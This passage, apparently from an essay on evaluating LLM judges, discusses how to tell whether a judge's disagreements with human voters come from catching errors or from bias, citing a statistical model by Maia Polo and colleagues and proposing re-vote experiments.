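The kinds of prompts on which a judge and voters disagree can also suggest why they disagree. Error detection is a plausible cause if they disagree mainly on mathematics, code and factual questions, but taste or bias is more likely if they disagree just as much on poems and birthday messages.

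Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, provide a statistical model for this kind of analysis. It treats the judge's underlying score as a multiple of people's score plus the effects of features such as length, tone or factual accuracy, and tests which effects differ from zero. A gap between the judge's and people's scores that depends on factual accuracy but not on length would support the judge. The model can't show who is right, because it measures every gap relative to people's preferences. Maia Polo and colleagues note that a gap can come from the judge's bias, people's bias or a harmless difference.

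Researchers could also show voters an error that the judge found and an independent expert confirmed, then ask them to vote again. Voters who change their minds probably missed the error the first time. Those who still prefer the same answer care more about something else, and a judge meant to predict their choices should account for that.
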